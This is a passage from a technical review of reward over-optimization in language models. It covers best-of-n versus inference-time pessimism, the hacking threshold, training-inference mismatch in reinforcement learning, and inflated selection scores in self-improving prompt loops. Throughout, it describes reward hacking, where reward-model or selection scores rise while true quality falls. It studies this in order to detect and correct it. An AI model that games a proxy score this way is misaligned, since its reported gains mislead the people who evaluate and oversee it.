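Best-of-n has a single setting. Raising n gives the system more chances to find a good response and, at the same time, more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put this into a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. Without constants and a logarithmic factor, and once n is large enough, it is

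$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary responses, and C is large if the base model seldom gives the responses the comparison policy favours. The second term follows from the limit described earlier. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as under the base model, so it can raise the average squared error by at most a factor of n. With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 for n = 10, falls to 0.2 for n = 100 and is back to 1.0 for n = 10,000.

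This is an upper bound, and the shortfall will be smaller for many reward models. But Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows with √n. In the worst case, even the best choice of n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε<sup>2/3</sup>, while another algorithm can achieve one proportional to ε.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the degree of caution. It gives each response a weight

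$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{R(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts or rejects responses at random so that the chance of returning each one is proportional to its weight. Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β at 1, λ is 2/3, and the method returns them with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β at 0.25, it always returns the top one, as best-of-n would.

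The weight increases linearly with the score, so no response can become more than roughly R<sub>max</sub>/β times as likely as before, where R<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible reward. For best-of-n the limit is n, which grows with the computing budget, whereas under pessimism the designers fix the limit, as they do with the quantilizer's 1/q. This guarantees a level of quality however many samples are drawn, though quality may still decline with n if it started above that level.

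In the experiments, several language models answered questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder problems) and parts of MMLU (college mathematics and chemistry). Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses per question, scored them with four reward models, and compared the methods on random subsets of up to 8,192. These are the changes in accuracy for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, relative to taking a single response:

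| Reward model | Best-of-n, n = 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, OASST, changing the search method turned a loss into a small gain, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Keeping best-of-n and switching from OASST to ARMO-RM made a difference of about 76 points. Pessimism hurt when the reward model was good, lowering the result by about 10 points with ARMO-RM.

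The comparison favours pessimism in one respect, because it used the best value of β but fixed n at 8,192, where best-of-n is most exposed to over-optimization. With a well-chosen n, the two methods performed similarly, and many of the differences across the other models and benchmarks were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that their benchmarks favoured best-of-n, because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in that setting if n is well chosen. Tasks graded on the quality of a whole proof might separate the methods more clearly, but the researchers left this for later work.

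### Choosing how hard to search

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) instead found the point where further search starts to hurt, which they call the hacking threshold, and stopped there. Beyond it, the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep rising while true quality falls.

Besides best-of-n, they studied two less aggressive selection methods. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks response i with probability proportional to e<sup>λR<sub>i</sub></sup>. With λ at 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and picks the highest-scoring one. This closely approximates the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty. If the scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence exceeds that of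 the optimal policy with the same average reward by at most 0.007.

A theorem in the paper states that true quality either moves in one direction as the search gets stronger or turns exactly once. Despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", this allows for quality that never stops improving. As stated, for any bounded measure of true quality, it is also too broad. Suppose the only good responses are those that the reward model ranks between the 50th and 60th percentiles and those in its top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is

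$$0.6^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

which is 10.1% for n = 1, 11.2% for n = 2, 1.5% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 1,000. Quality rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the single turning point does hold if true quality rises and then falls just once along the reward model's ranking, which may be the common case. Otherwise, a team that stops at the first peak could miss a much higher one.

The HedgeTune algorithm searches for the turning point using a sample of responses that have both reward-model scores and true scores. For soft best-of-n, the turning point is the λ at which the two scores are no longer correlated among the selected responses. Raising λ further would favour responses with higher reward-model scores, but these no longer tend to be better responses.

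In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and altered the scores so that, among the top 5%, a higher score meant lower quality. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Ordinary best-of-n would be expected to have problems at about that size, because a batch of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one response from the faulty 5%.

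A more realistic test followed Gao and colleagues in training small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. The researchers varied the amount of training data, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Some of these reward models led to over-optimization, and in those cases tuning n or λ recovered the peak. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

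Tuning λ or n this way requires true scores, so the gentler search uses information about V that ordinary best-of-n does not, and part of the improvement comes from that information. The approach is practical if a team can get true scores from a judge for a one-time calibration but not for every response.

A system can also apply the same softening while it develops a solution, instead of at the end. Khalaf and colleagues liken soft best-of-n to a particle method for reasoning problems. The system develops several partial solutions, called particles, and after each step it draws a new set from them at random, favouring those with higher scores. Beam search would keep only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose three wrong partial solutions score 0.9 and the only right one scores 0.6. A beam of two always discards the right one. If the system instead makes four random draws with replacement, with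 probabilities proportional to e<sup>score</sup>, the right one survives 59% of the time. If the scores were reversed, the beam would always keep the right solution, but the random draws would sometimes lose it.

### What a gentler search can show

A gentler search can give better results than a stronger one even when the fault lies in the scorer rather than the stronger search. Suppose the scorer gives response A a 2 and response B a 1, but A is worthless and B is worth 1. A perfect search returns A, for a value of 0, while choosing by coin flip gives an average value of 0.5. The coin flip does better only because it picks the lower-scored response half the time. If the scorer had ranked B first, the perfect search would have returned a value of 1, and the coin flip would still have averaged 0.5.

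Pessimism and soft best-of-n are far better designed than a coin flip, but they work against a faulty reward model for the same reason. They can be the right remedy, especially for a team that can't improve its reward model, even if the search didn't cause the damage.

Experiments with a fixed scorer can also show that the search is at fault. In the translation study, going from greedy search to a beam of 10 reduced search errors and raised BLEU by a point. Greedy search was missing translations that were better by both the model's score and BLEU, so that loss was an optimizer error. Exact search then exposed the objective error, which was far larger. With the same model and score, which error mattered depended on how thorough the search already was.

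These experiments don't update the model's weights, so they can't reveal faults that arise only in training, such as a KL penalty with the wrong gradient or a policy that commits too early to a mediocre response.

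## Training experiments with a fixed reward

To study faults that arise only in training, researchers keep the reward, the data and the starting model the same and change one part of the training procedure. If a run that used to fail now succeeds, the reward alone can't explain the failure. The most informative recent experiments concern a software fault in which the program that generates a model's responses and the program that trains the model on them assign different probabilities to the same token.

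### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Reinforcement learning usually runs a language model in two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates responses quickly, and a training engine, such as FSDP, computes the gradients. After an update, the system copies the new weights to the inference engine. The two engines should then compute the same probability for any given token, but they usually don't. Researchers call this difference training-inference mismatch.

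Much of it comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a four-bit format that has no number between 2 and 3. Adding 0.5 and 0.5, then 2, gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds down to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again.

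Real engines mostly use 8 or 16 bits, so each error is much smaller, but a model performs very many additions. The two engines often use different kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor), which add numbers in different orders. Even a single kernel may change its order when it processes a different number of responses at once.

The consequences are usually tiny but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the sentence "The problem states that there exist real numbers", written by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The two engines gave most of the words nearly the same probability. But after "states", the inference engine produced "that", while the training engine gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

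The policy gradient is correct only if the samples come from the policy whose probabilities it differentiates. When the inference and training engines compute different probabilities, the reward R depends on the inference engine's policy, but the updates follow a surrogate S that depends on the training engine's probabilities.

### Removing the mismatch

The same study introduced an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, and the kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This makes generation slower, so VeXact is mainly a diagnostic tool.

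The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. This model is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Training used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes a single update from each batch, so no samples came from an older policy. The validation problems came from AIME 2024, a math competition.

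| Inference engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

This is strong evidence of an optimizer error, because both runs used the same reward and the matched run earned far more of it. Tuning the reward to improve the vLLM run would not have fixed that error. The study reports only one random seed for each engine at this size, but a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed the same contrast.

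### Two ways to handle the old probabilities

When GRPO makes several updates from one batch, it weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. The training code can recompute the old probability with the training engine, or it can use the one that the inference engine recorded, an option called bypass:

$$r_{\text{recompute}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}, \qquad r_{\text{bypass}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}}$$

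The current probability π<sub>θ</sub> comes from the training engine in both cases. If the engines match, the two ratios are equal. Otherwise, each ratio causes a different problem.

Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the training engine gives it 0.1. The token then appears twice as often as it would under the training engine's policy, so each occurrence should get half weight. Before the first update, the recomputed ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which gives each occurrence full weight. The bypass ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which gives the correct half weight.

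In GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. To see why, the VeXact study calculated each token's contribution to the loss with both ratios. The two results differed consistently depending on the sign of the advantage, with larger shifts for tokens with negative advantages. Such an error accumulates over many updates, whereas random noise would tend to cancel.

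The usual monitors did not show the early decline. Teams often track the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy before the update, using the k1 and k3 estimators. With recomputation, both estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps because both probabilities in the ratio came from the training engine, and the inference engine's probabilities were not used. k1 can also be positive for some tokens and negative for others, so changes cancel in the average. Comparing the two engines' probabilities under the same weights would be a more direct check.

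With bypass, the reward also dropped to about 0.4 but didn't go to zero, and the KL estimates rose noticeably. The proposed explanation is that the ratio is correct but the gradient still comes from the training engine. An update can raise a token's probability in that engine through rounding errors that don't exist in the inference engine, so the model's actual behaviour doesn't improve.

To check this, the experimenters recalculated the probabilities of earlier tokens after each update. An update should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Over the first ten steps of training on GSM8K, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when using VeXact. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The figure ignores the size of each change, so many of the wrong moves may have been negligible,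 and it covers only the start of a run with the small model.

### Correcting for mismatch afterwards

Matching the engines exactly is expensive, so most teams correct the updates instead. Truncated importance sampling applies the importance weight used for samples from an older policy to the two engines instead, up to a cap:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}},\; C\right)$$

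Multiplying the recomputed ratio by the uncapped weight gives the bypass ratio. The cap, often 2, keeps a few tokens with huge ratios from dominating the update but adds some bias. Another remedy, sequence rejection, discards a whole response when the engines assign it probabilities that differ too much.

In the tests with Qwen3-1.7B, combining the two remedies came close to matching the VeXact run. Rejecting responses based on disagreement between the engines worked better than rejecting them based on how far the policy had moved. But rejection can discard useful responses, and a team without a matched run for comparison has little to guide its choice of thresholds.

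A badly chosen correction for training-inference mismatch can do more damage than the mismatch itself. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, on GSM8K in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 28.9% before training and 31.0% after training with no correction. With truncated importance sampling, it was 31.4% at a cap of 2 but 8.9% at a cap of 1.13.

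To explain this, Yu and colleagues separate the engines' disagreement from the token's probability. If p is the training engine's probability for a token, the ratio between the engines is

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the difference between the engines' log-odds for the token. They found that the spread of ε hardly depends on p. The ratio, however, depends on it strongly. If e<sup>ε</sup> is 3, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1 and only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A low fixed cap therefore acts mostly on tokens the model is unsure about.

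Their alternative sets the cap at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which treats equal disagreements roughly equally. It raised the average to 34.8%, the best of the ten training methods they compared. It also came first on two other models, though on Qwen3-30B-A3B it only improved the score from 68.3% with no correction to 69.9%. None of the three models collapsed without correction, so mismatch doesn't always make training collapse.

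### Precision or step size

Researchers disagree about what turns a small numerical difference into a collapse. Qi and colleagues (2025) propose using a more precise number format. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, keeps 8 significant binary digits, while FP16 keeps 11, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. Marek and Ryabinin accept that switching both engines to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch, though it doesn't eliminate it.

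Later tests suggest that precision is only part of the answer. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, FP16 scored within 0.3 points of no correction on all three models. They also found that in an ordinary model, the differences between the engines were small and consistent with BF16 rounding. A mixture-of-experts model showed the same small differences plus a heavy tail of large ones. When two experts score almost equally, a slight rounding difference can make the engines select different ones, which changes everything computed afterwards. The tail grew heavier as the engines selected different experts in more layers.

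In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch between training and inference engines is an optimization problem. In their BF16 run of Qwen3-4B-Base, validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, at about the same time as the mismatch surged, and an FP16 run collapsed in much the same way. Cutting the learning rate from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> kept the mismatch low. If the mismatch came only from fixed rounding errors, the size of the updates shouldn't have mattered, so they suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where the engines' outputs differ more.

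A low learning rate slows the early, healthy part of training, so they looked for a warning sign that could trigger a reduction in the rate. The average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, well before the collapse. In their theory, the upper limit on the gradient error grows with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. On the 4B model, where the jump came near step 110, halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed it.

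These results don't contradict the VeXact experiment. A collapse may need both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it, in which case removing either one would help. But the learning-rate test is weaker evidence about the cause, because smaller updates affect the rest of training too. Smaller updates also don't remove bias from the gradient. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, a learning rate ten times lower cuts the penalty for noise a hundredfold, but it cuts both the progress per step and the main effect of bias only about tenfold.

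### Drift toward a moving target

Marek and Ryabinin argue that bias is the main problem. Let p be the training engine's policy, q the inference engine's, and s the gradient of log p for the sampled token. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

The covariance reflects which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, called drift, doesn't depend on that information and pulls the training engine toward the inference engine wherever the expected reward is positive. When the engines match, E[s] is zero for the same reason that k1 in the loss averages to zero, so the drift disappears.

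Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B, which both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine initially gives A a probability of 50%. The inference engine's logit for A is always 0.08 higher, so it starts by picking A 52% of the time. The average update then raises A's logit by 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 times the step size. If the inference engine stayed fixed, A's probability would stop rising at 52%. But each update also changes the inference engine, so its logit for A stays 0.08 higher. With a step size of 1, A reaches 90% after about 170 updates and keeps rising.

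This explains why a model can learn safely from a fixed set of another model's outputs, even if they differ greatly from its own, yet collapse when trained on samples from a slightly distorted copy of itself. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it. For example, the expected advantage is still positive after a promising start to a response.

Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea by removing only the drift. Their method, score centering, subtracts E[s] from s and leaves the mismatch in place. In the example, it would subtract 0.02 from every sample's gradient, and A would stay at 50% on average. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base while storing the inference engine's numbers at progressively lower precision:

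| Inference engine | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Stable, 58% | – | – |
| 8-bit, with a 4-bit memory of earlier tokens | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer memory | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The percentages are training accuracy. Drift was clearly a major cause of these collapses, since removing only the drift kept training stable. It probably wasn't the only harm, because accuracy still fell as precision dropped. The experimenters deliberately made the mismatch severe, since milder versions didn't show differences between the best methods within their budget. They expect ordinary mismatch to cause the same drift more slowly. That could explain why some teams find low-precision inference engines stable, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 team saw runs diverge despite trying to minimize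 mismatch.

An experiment that deliberately added errors also points to bias. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with a stable way of training Qwen3-30B-A3B, then multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch between the engines grew during training, faster for larger multipliers, and performance declined. Multiplying each token's weight by random noise that averaged 1 caused no such growth. A biased update can therefore cause the mismatch as well as result from it, which allows a feedback loop.

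The uncorrected runs also show why mixture-of-experts models are more fragile. Over the same number of steps, the mismatch grew by 88% in the 30B mixture-of-experts model but by only 2% in an ordinary 7B model.

### A report from a model developer

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a model for text, images and audio, describes a similar collapse during reinforcement learning on questions about images. The policy became more random, the mismatch grew, and the gradients surged. The model began producing garbled text, and reward then fell.

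A single token often triggered the problem. The inference engine might give it a probability above 40% and the training engine only 1%, while the two differed by about 0.1 percentage points on the rest of the response. The text after that token became unreliable. Methods that average the ratio of training to inference probability over a whole response can miss such a token. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single ratio of 0.01/0.4 lowers the geometric mean from 1 to 0.996.

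Importance-sampling corrections delayed the collapse by only a few steps. The developers stabilized training by discarding any response that was unusually random or contained even one token to which the engines assigned very different probabilities.

This report shows that the problem occurs outside controlled studies, but it can't establish the cause because it includes no run with matched engines. A policy that is already failing may produce more improbable tokens, for which the engines' probabilities differ more, so mismatch could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The filter doesn't establish the cause either, because it removes garbled responses whatever their source, which might help even if mismatch didn't produce them.

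### Four ways to apply a KL penalty

Experimenters can also change the optimizer while keeping the reward fixed by varying how they implement the KL penalty. As explained earlier, training code can put the k1 or k3 estimator in either the reward or the loss, and only k1 in the reward gives the intended gradient. Shah and colleagues compared all four configurations, first on a model small enough to calculate the right answer.

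Their toy model writes a string of zeros and ones. The probability that the next digit is a one depends on how many ones came before:

$$p_t = \sigma(a + b\,c_{t-1})$$

Here c<sub>t−1</sub> is the number of ones so far, σ is the logistic function, and a and b are the model's only parameters. The reference is a second model of the same form. The exact KL divergence and its gradient have known formulas, so the researchers could measure each configuration's error over 200 trials of 1,000 strings. The bias was low for k1 in the reward and high for the other three configurations.

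They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with an answer checker as the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, with β between 0.05 and 1, and made one update per batch so that every sample came from the current policy.

| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best accuracy |
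| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, with lower accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse for every β |

A biased gradient therefore doesn't always cause a collapse, and the kind of bias matters. k3 in the loss still restrains the policy, while k1 in the loss only adds noise, and that noise may explain the unstable runs. With k1 in the loss, the stable Qwen runs did about as well as runs without a penalty, and Llama was unstable at three of the four penalty strengths. When Qwen was trained with four updates per batch instead of one, every run with k1 in the loss collapsed, perhaps because the later updates used samples from an older policy.

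Training with k3 in the loss was stable but gave lower accuracy than training with k1 in the reward. With β at 0.05, k1 in the reward gave Qwen an average relative gain of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and gave Llama gains of 16% and 4%. Comparing the two methods at the same β is not quite fair, because the same coefficient pulls the model toward the reference model with different strength in each.

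A further test avoids much of this difficulty by putting the estimator in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both terms of the gradient, so the total is correct for both k1 and k3. In the earlier two-token example, k3 contributes 1.23 through the reward and 0.50 through the loss, which add up to the correct 1.73. Although k3 in the reward alone wrecks training, Qwen trained with k3 in both places did better than with k3 in the loss alone and about as well as with k1 in the reward.

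Accuracy fell as β rose, even with the correct penalty. With an answer checker as the reward, staying close to the original model may have had little benefit. The penalty was more useful when samples came from much older policies. Training was then unstable without a penalty, and k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilized it, although neither has an unbiased gradient in that setting.

### Over-optimization or simple collapse

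A falling reward shows that training went wrong, but over-optimization also requires the surrogate to keep rising. Most of these experiments recorded only R, the reward that sampled responses earned. By that standard, the vLLM runs and LongCat-Next's failure are simple collapses. The bypass run was over-optimization if the explanation of it is right, because the updates would have improved the policy as the training engine computed it while the responses got worse. The study didn't measure whether that surrogate rose.

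When each batch gets one update, the unstable runs with k1 in the loss look like simple collapse, since the optimizer cannot exploit noise. k3 in the loss caused neither problem, but it led training to a somewhat worse policy.

k3 in the reward is a better candidate for over-optimization. For a single choice, the penalty that its updates actually reduce is the intended divergence minus the exchanged one, D(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) − D(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π). Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each:

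| Policy's probability for A | Intended divergence | Penalty the updates reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | −0.14 |
| 1% | 0.64 | −0.98 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | −3.22 |

As the policy's probability of A falls toward zero, the policy moves away from the reference model, yet the penalty it is trained on keeps falling, with no lower limit. Shah and colleagues didn't track this quantity in their language-model runs, so the calculation shows only a possible cause of the collapse.

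Dong and colleagues made the most direct measurement. In the run that counted rare tokens twice, they tracked the extra term this added to the objective, which is roughly the sum of the advantages of all rare tokens. That sum can rise because the better responses in each group contain more rare tokens than the worse ones, even if no more answers are right. It grew abnormally as performance fell, and it did not grow this way in the undistorted run. This closely fits the definition of over-optimization, but the researchers introduced the distortion themselves, and nobody has yet made the same measurement in a run that failed from ordinary mismatch.

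## Re-scoring selected systems on held-out data

When a team picks a system for its score on a small selection set, that score, S, tends to be too high. Scoring the system again on examples not used to choose it gives an estimate of R without the selection bias. The difference between the two scores estimates the optimizer error.

### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

The most detailed study of this kind is *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, by Litao Hu and Yutong Tang. In their experiments, a language model starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, a proposer, usually the same model, is given the current instruction and four examples that the model got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores the new versions on a selection set, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores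 higher, a rule known as greedy acceptance. The loop reuses the same selection set in all 20 rounds, as most such systems do.

The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. For each task, Hu and Tang set aside 600 examples that the loop never used for selection or feedback. They later found that 12 of the TREC questions appeared word for word in the remaining data, but removing them didn't change the conclusions.

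They preregistered the main study by writing down its hypotheses and design before the first run. In their earlier, exploratory runs, the proposer learned from failed examples in the selection set, so a larger set also gave it more to learn from. The preregistered runs took these examples from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The study used four settings, each with eight random seeds and selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 examples. The researchers report one deviation, which is that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished. They later changed the script only to fix an output error.

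### How large the overstatement should be

Hu and Tang derive a formula for how much the best-scoring rewrite in a round should overstate its gain. Rearranged, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain}] = \kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

Here s is the spread of the rewrites' true quality, e is the size of the noise that differs from one rewrite to another, and κ<sub>K</sub> is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four rewrites. The full formula adds an error that all the rewrites share, because the loop compares each with the current instruction on the same examples. This error averages zero on a fresh selection set.

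Suppose s is 6 points and e is 8 points with 16 selection examples. The measured gains then have a spread of √(36 + 64) = 10 points, so the highest of the four is about 10.3 points above their average. The shrinkage factor introduced earlier is 36/100, so about 3.7 points of that lead are real and 6.6 are luck. With 256 examples, e falls to 2 points and the overstatement falls to about 0.7 points.

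The formula applies to the best rewrite whether or not the loop accepts it. When most rewrites are bad, accepting only apparent improvements increases the overstatement. For example, suppose a single rewrite is worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured gain is correct on average, but the loop accepts it only when noise makes it look better than the current instruction. When it is accepted, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

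With this filter and estimates of the rewrites' quality from separate pilot runs, the model predicted that scores for rewrites accepted in the first round would be overstated by an average of 9.0 points with 16 examples and 3.8 points with 64. The observed averages were 9.1 and 3.2. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. On Banking77 with 16 examples, the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9, though this was based on only four accepted rewrites.

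### Higher scores without better accuracy

The table shows the preregistered results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction.

| Task and Qwen2.5 model | Gap, 16 examples | Gap, 256 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
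| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

Banking77 with 16 examples fits the definition of over-optimization. The selection score rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. The same rule scored both sets of answers, so a flaw in that rule is unlikely to explain the difference.

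On TREC, the small selection set also led to worse choices. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose about 10 points less with 16 examples than with 256. On GSM8K, the larger set made the reported score much more accurate but had no clear effect on the real gain.

These loops had many chances to select rewrites that scored well only by luck, because real improvements were rare. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out examples. The first rewrites of the one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC at least three-quarters did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

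The same problem occurred with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when optimization started from a competent instruction. With 16 selection examples, the reported gain on TREC averaged 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. With 256 examples, the reported gain averaged 6.0 points and the held-out gain averaged 4.6. These averages include four seeds that the researchers added after seeing results from the first four.

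### Prompt optimizers and benchmark winners

Hu and Tang also tested two widely used tools for improving prompts. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining its failures and returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions and searches it using validation scores. The table compares each tool's gain on its validation set with its gain on the 600 held-out examples, averaged over five seeds.

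| Tool and task | Measured gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Measured gain, 256 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 examples, validation scores overstated the gain from GEPA by up to 26.5 points and the gain from MIPROv2 by up to 6.6. For MIPROv2 on Banking77, the overstatement fell from 6.6 points to 2.4 with the larger set, but this drop could be chance (p = 0.27). These findings don't imply that GEPA's published results are inflated, because its developers report accuracy on separate test sets.

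A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not produce better instructions. Each run had the same budget of 2,250 scored answers, enough for 91 candidates with 16 validation examples but only 9 with 256. Searching more candidates with the smaller set apparently made up for its noisier scores. MIPROv2 considered almost the same instructions with either set, and the larger set nearly doubled its real gain on TREC but took 16 times as much scoring.

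Selection bias can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning helped. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two automatic tuners to find prompts for eleven open models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They scored each shortlist of prompts on a separate pool of questions. The highest score in a shortlist averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. For math prompts found by random search, using that score to judge whether tuning beat the default prompt gave the right answer in only 21 of 44 cases.

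SIREN, the proposed alternative, splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score the weighted mix. SIREN gave the right verdict in 42 of the 44 cases. The comparison favours SIREN, however, because the reference value assumes the same weighting rule. Under that rule, a prompt that scores 5 percentage points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. Part of the apparent overstatement may therefore be the real advantage of using the best prompt instead of a mix. SIREN's statistical guarantees also don't cover the search that produced the shortlist.

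### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tested this on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection examples and checked every accepted change on 120 fresh ones. One experiment began with a harmful instruction, so the proposer could make one large improvement by removing it. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the fresh examples. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance then made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% failed the check, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

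Shawn's method, PACE, treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and considers only examples that one instruction gets right and the other gets wrong. Each win for the new instruction multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss halves it. PACE accepts the new instruction if the stake reaches 20. If the new instruction is no better, the chance of this is at most 5%. That limit applies to each decision separately, so false acceptances can still accumulate over a long run.

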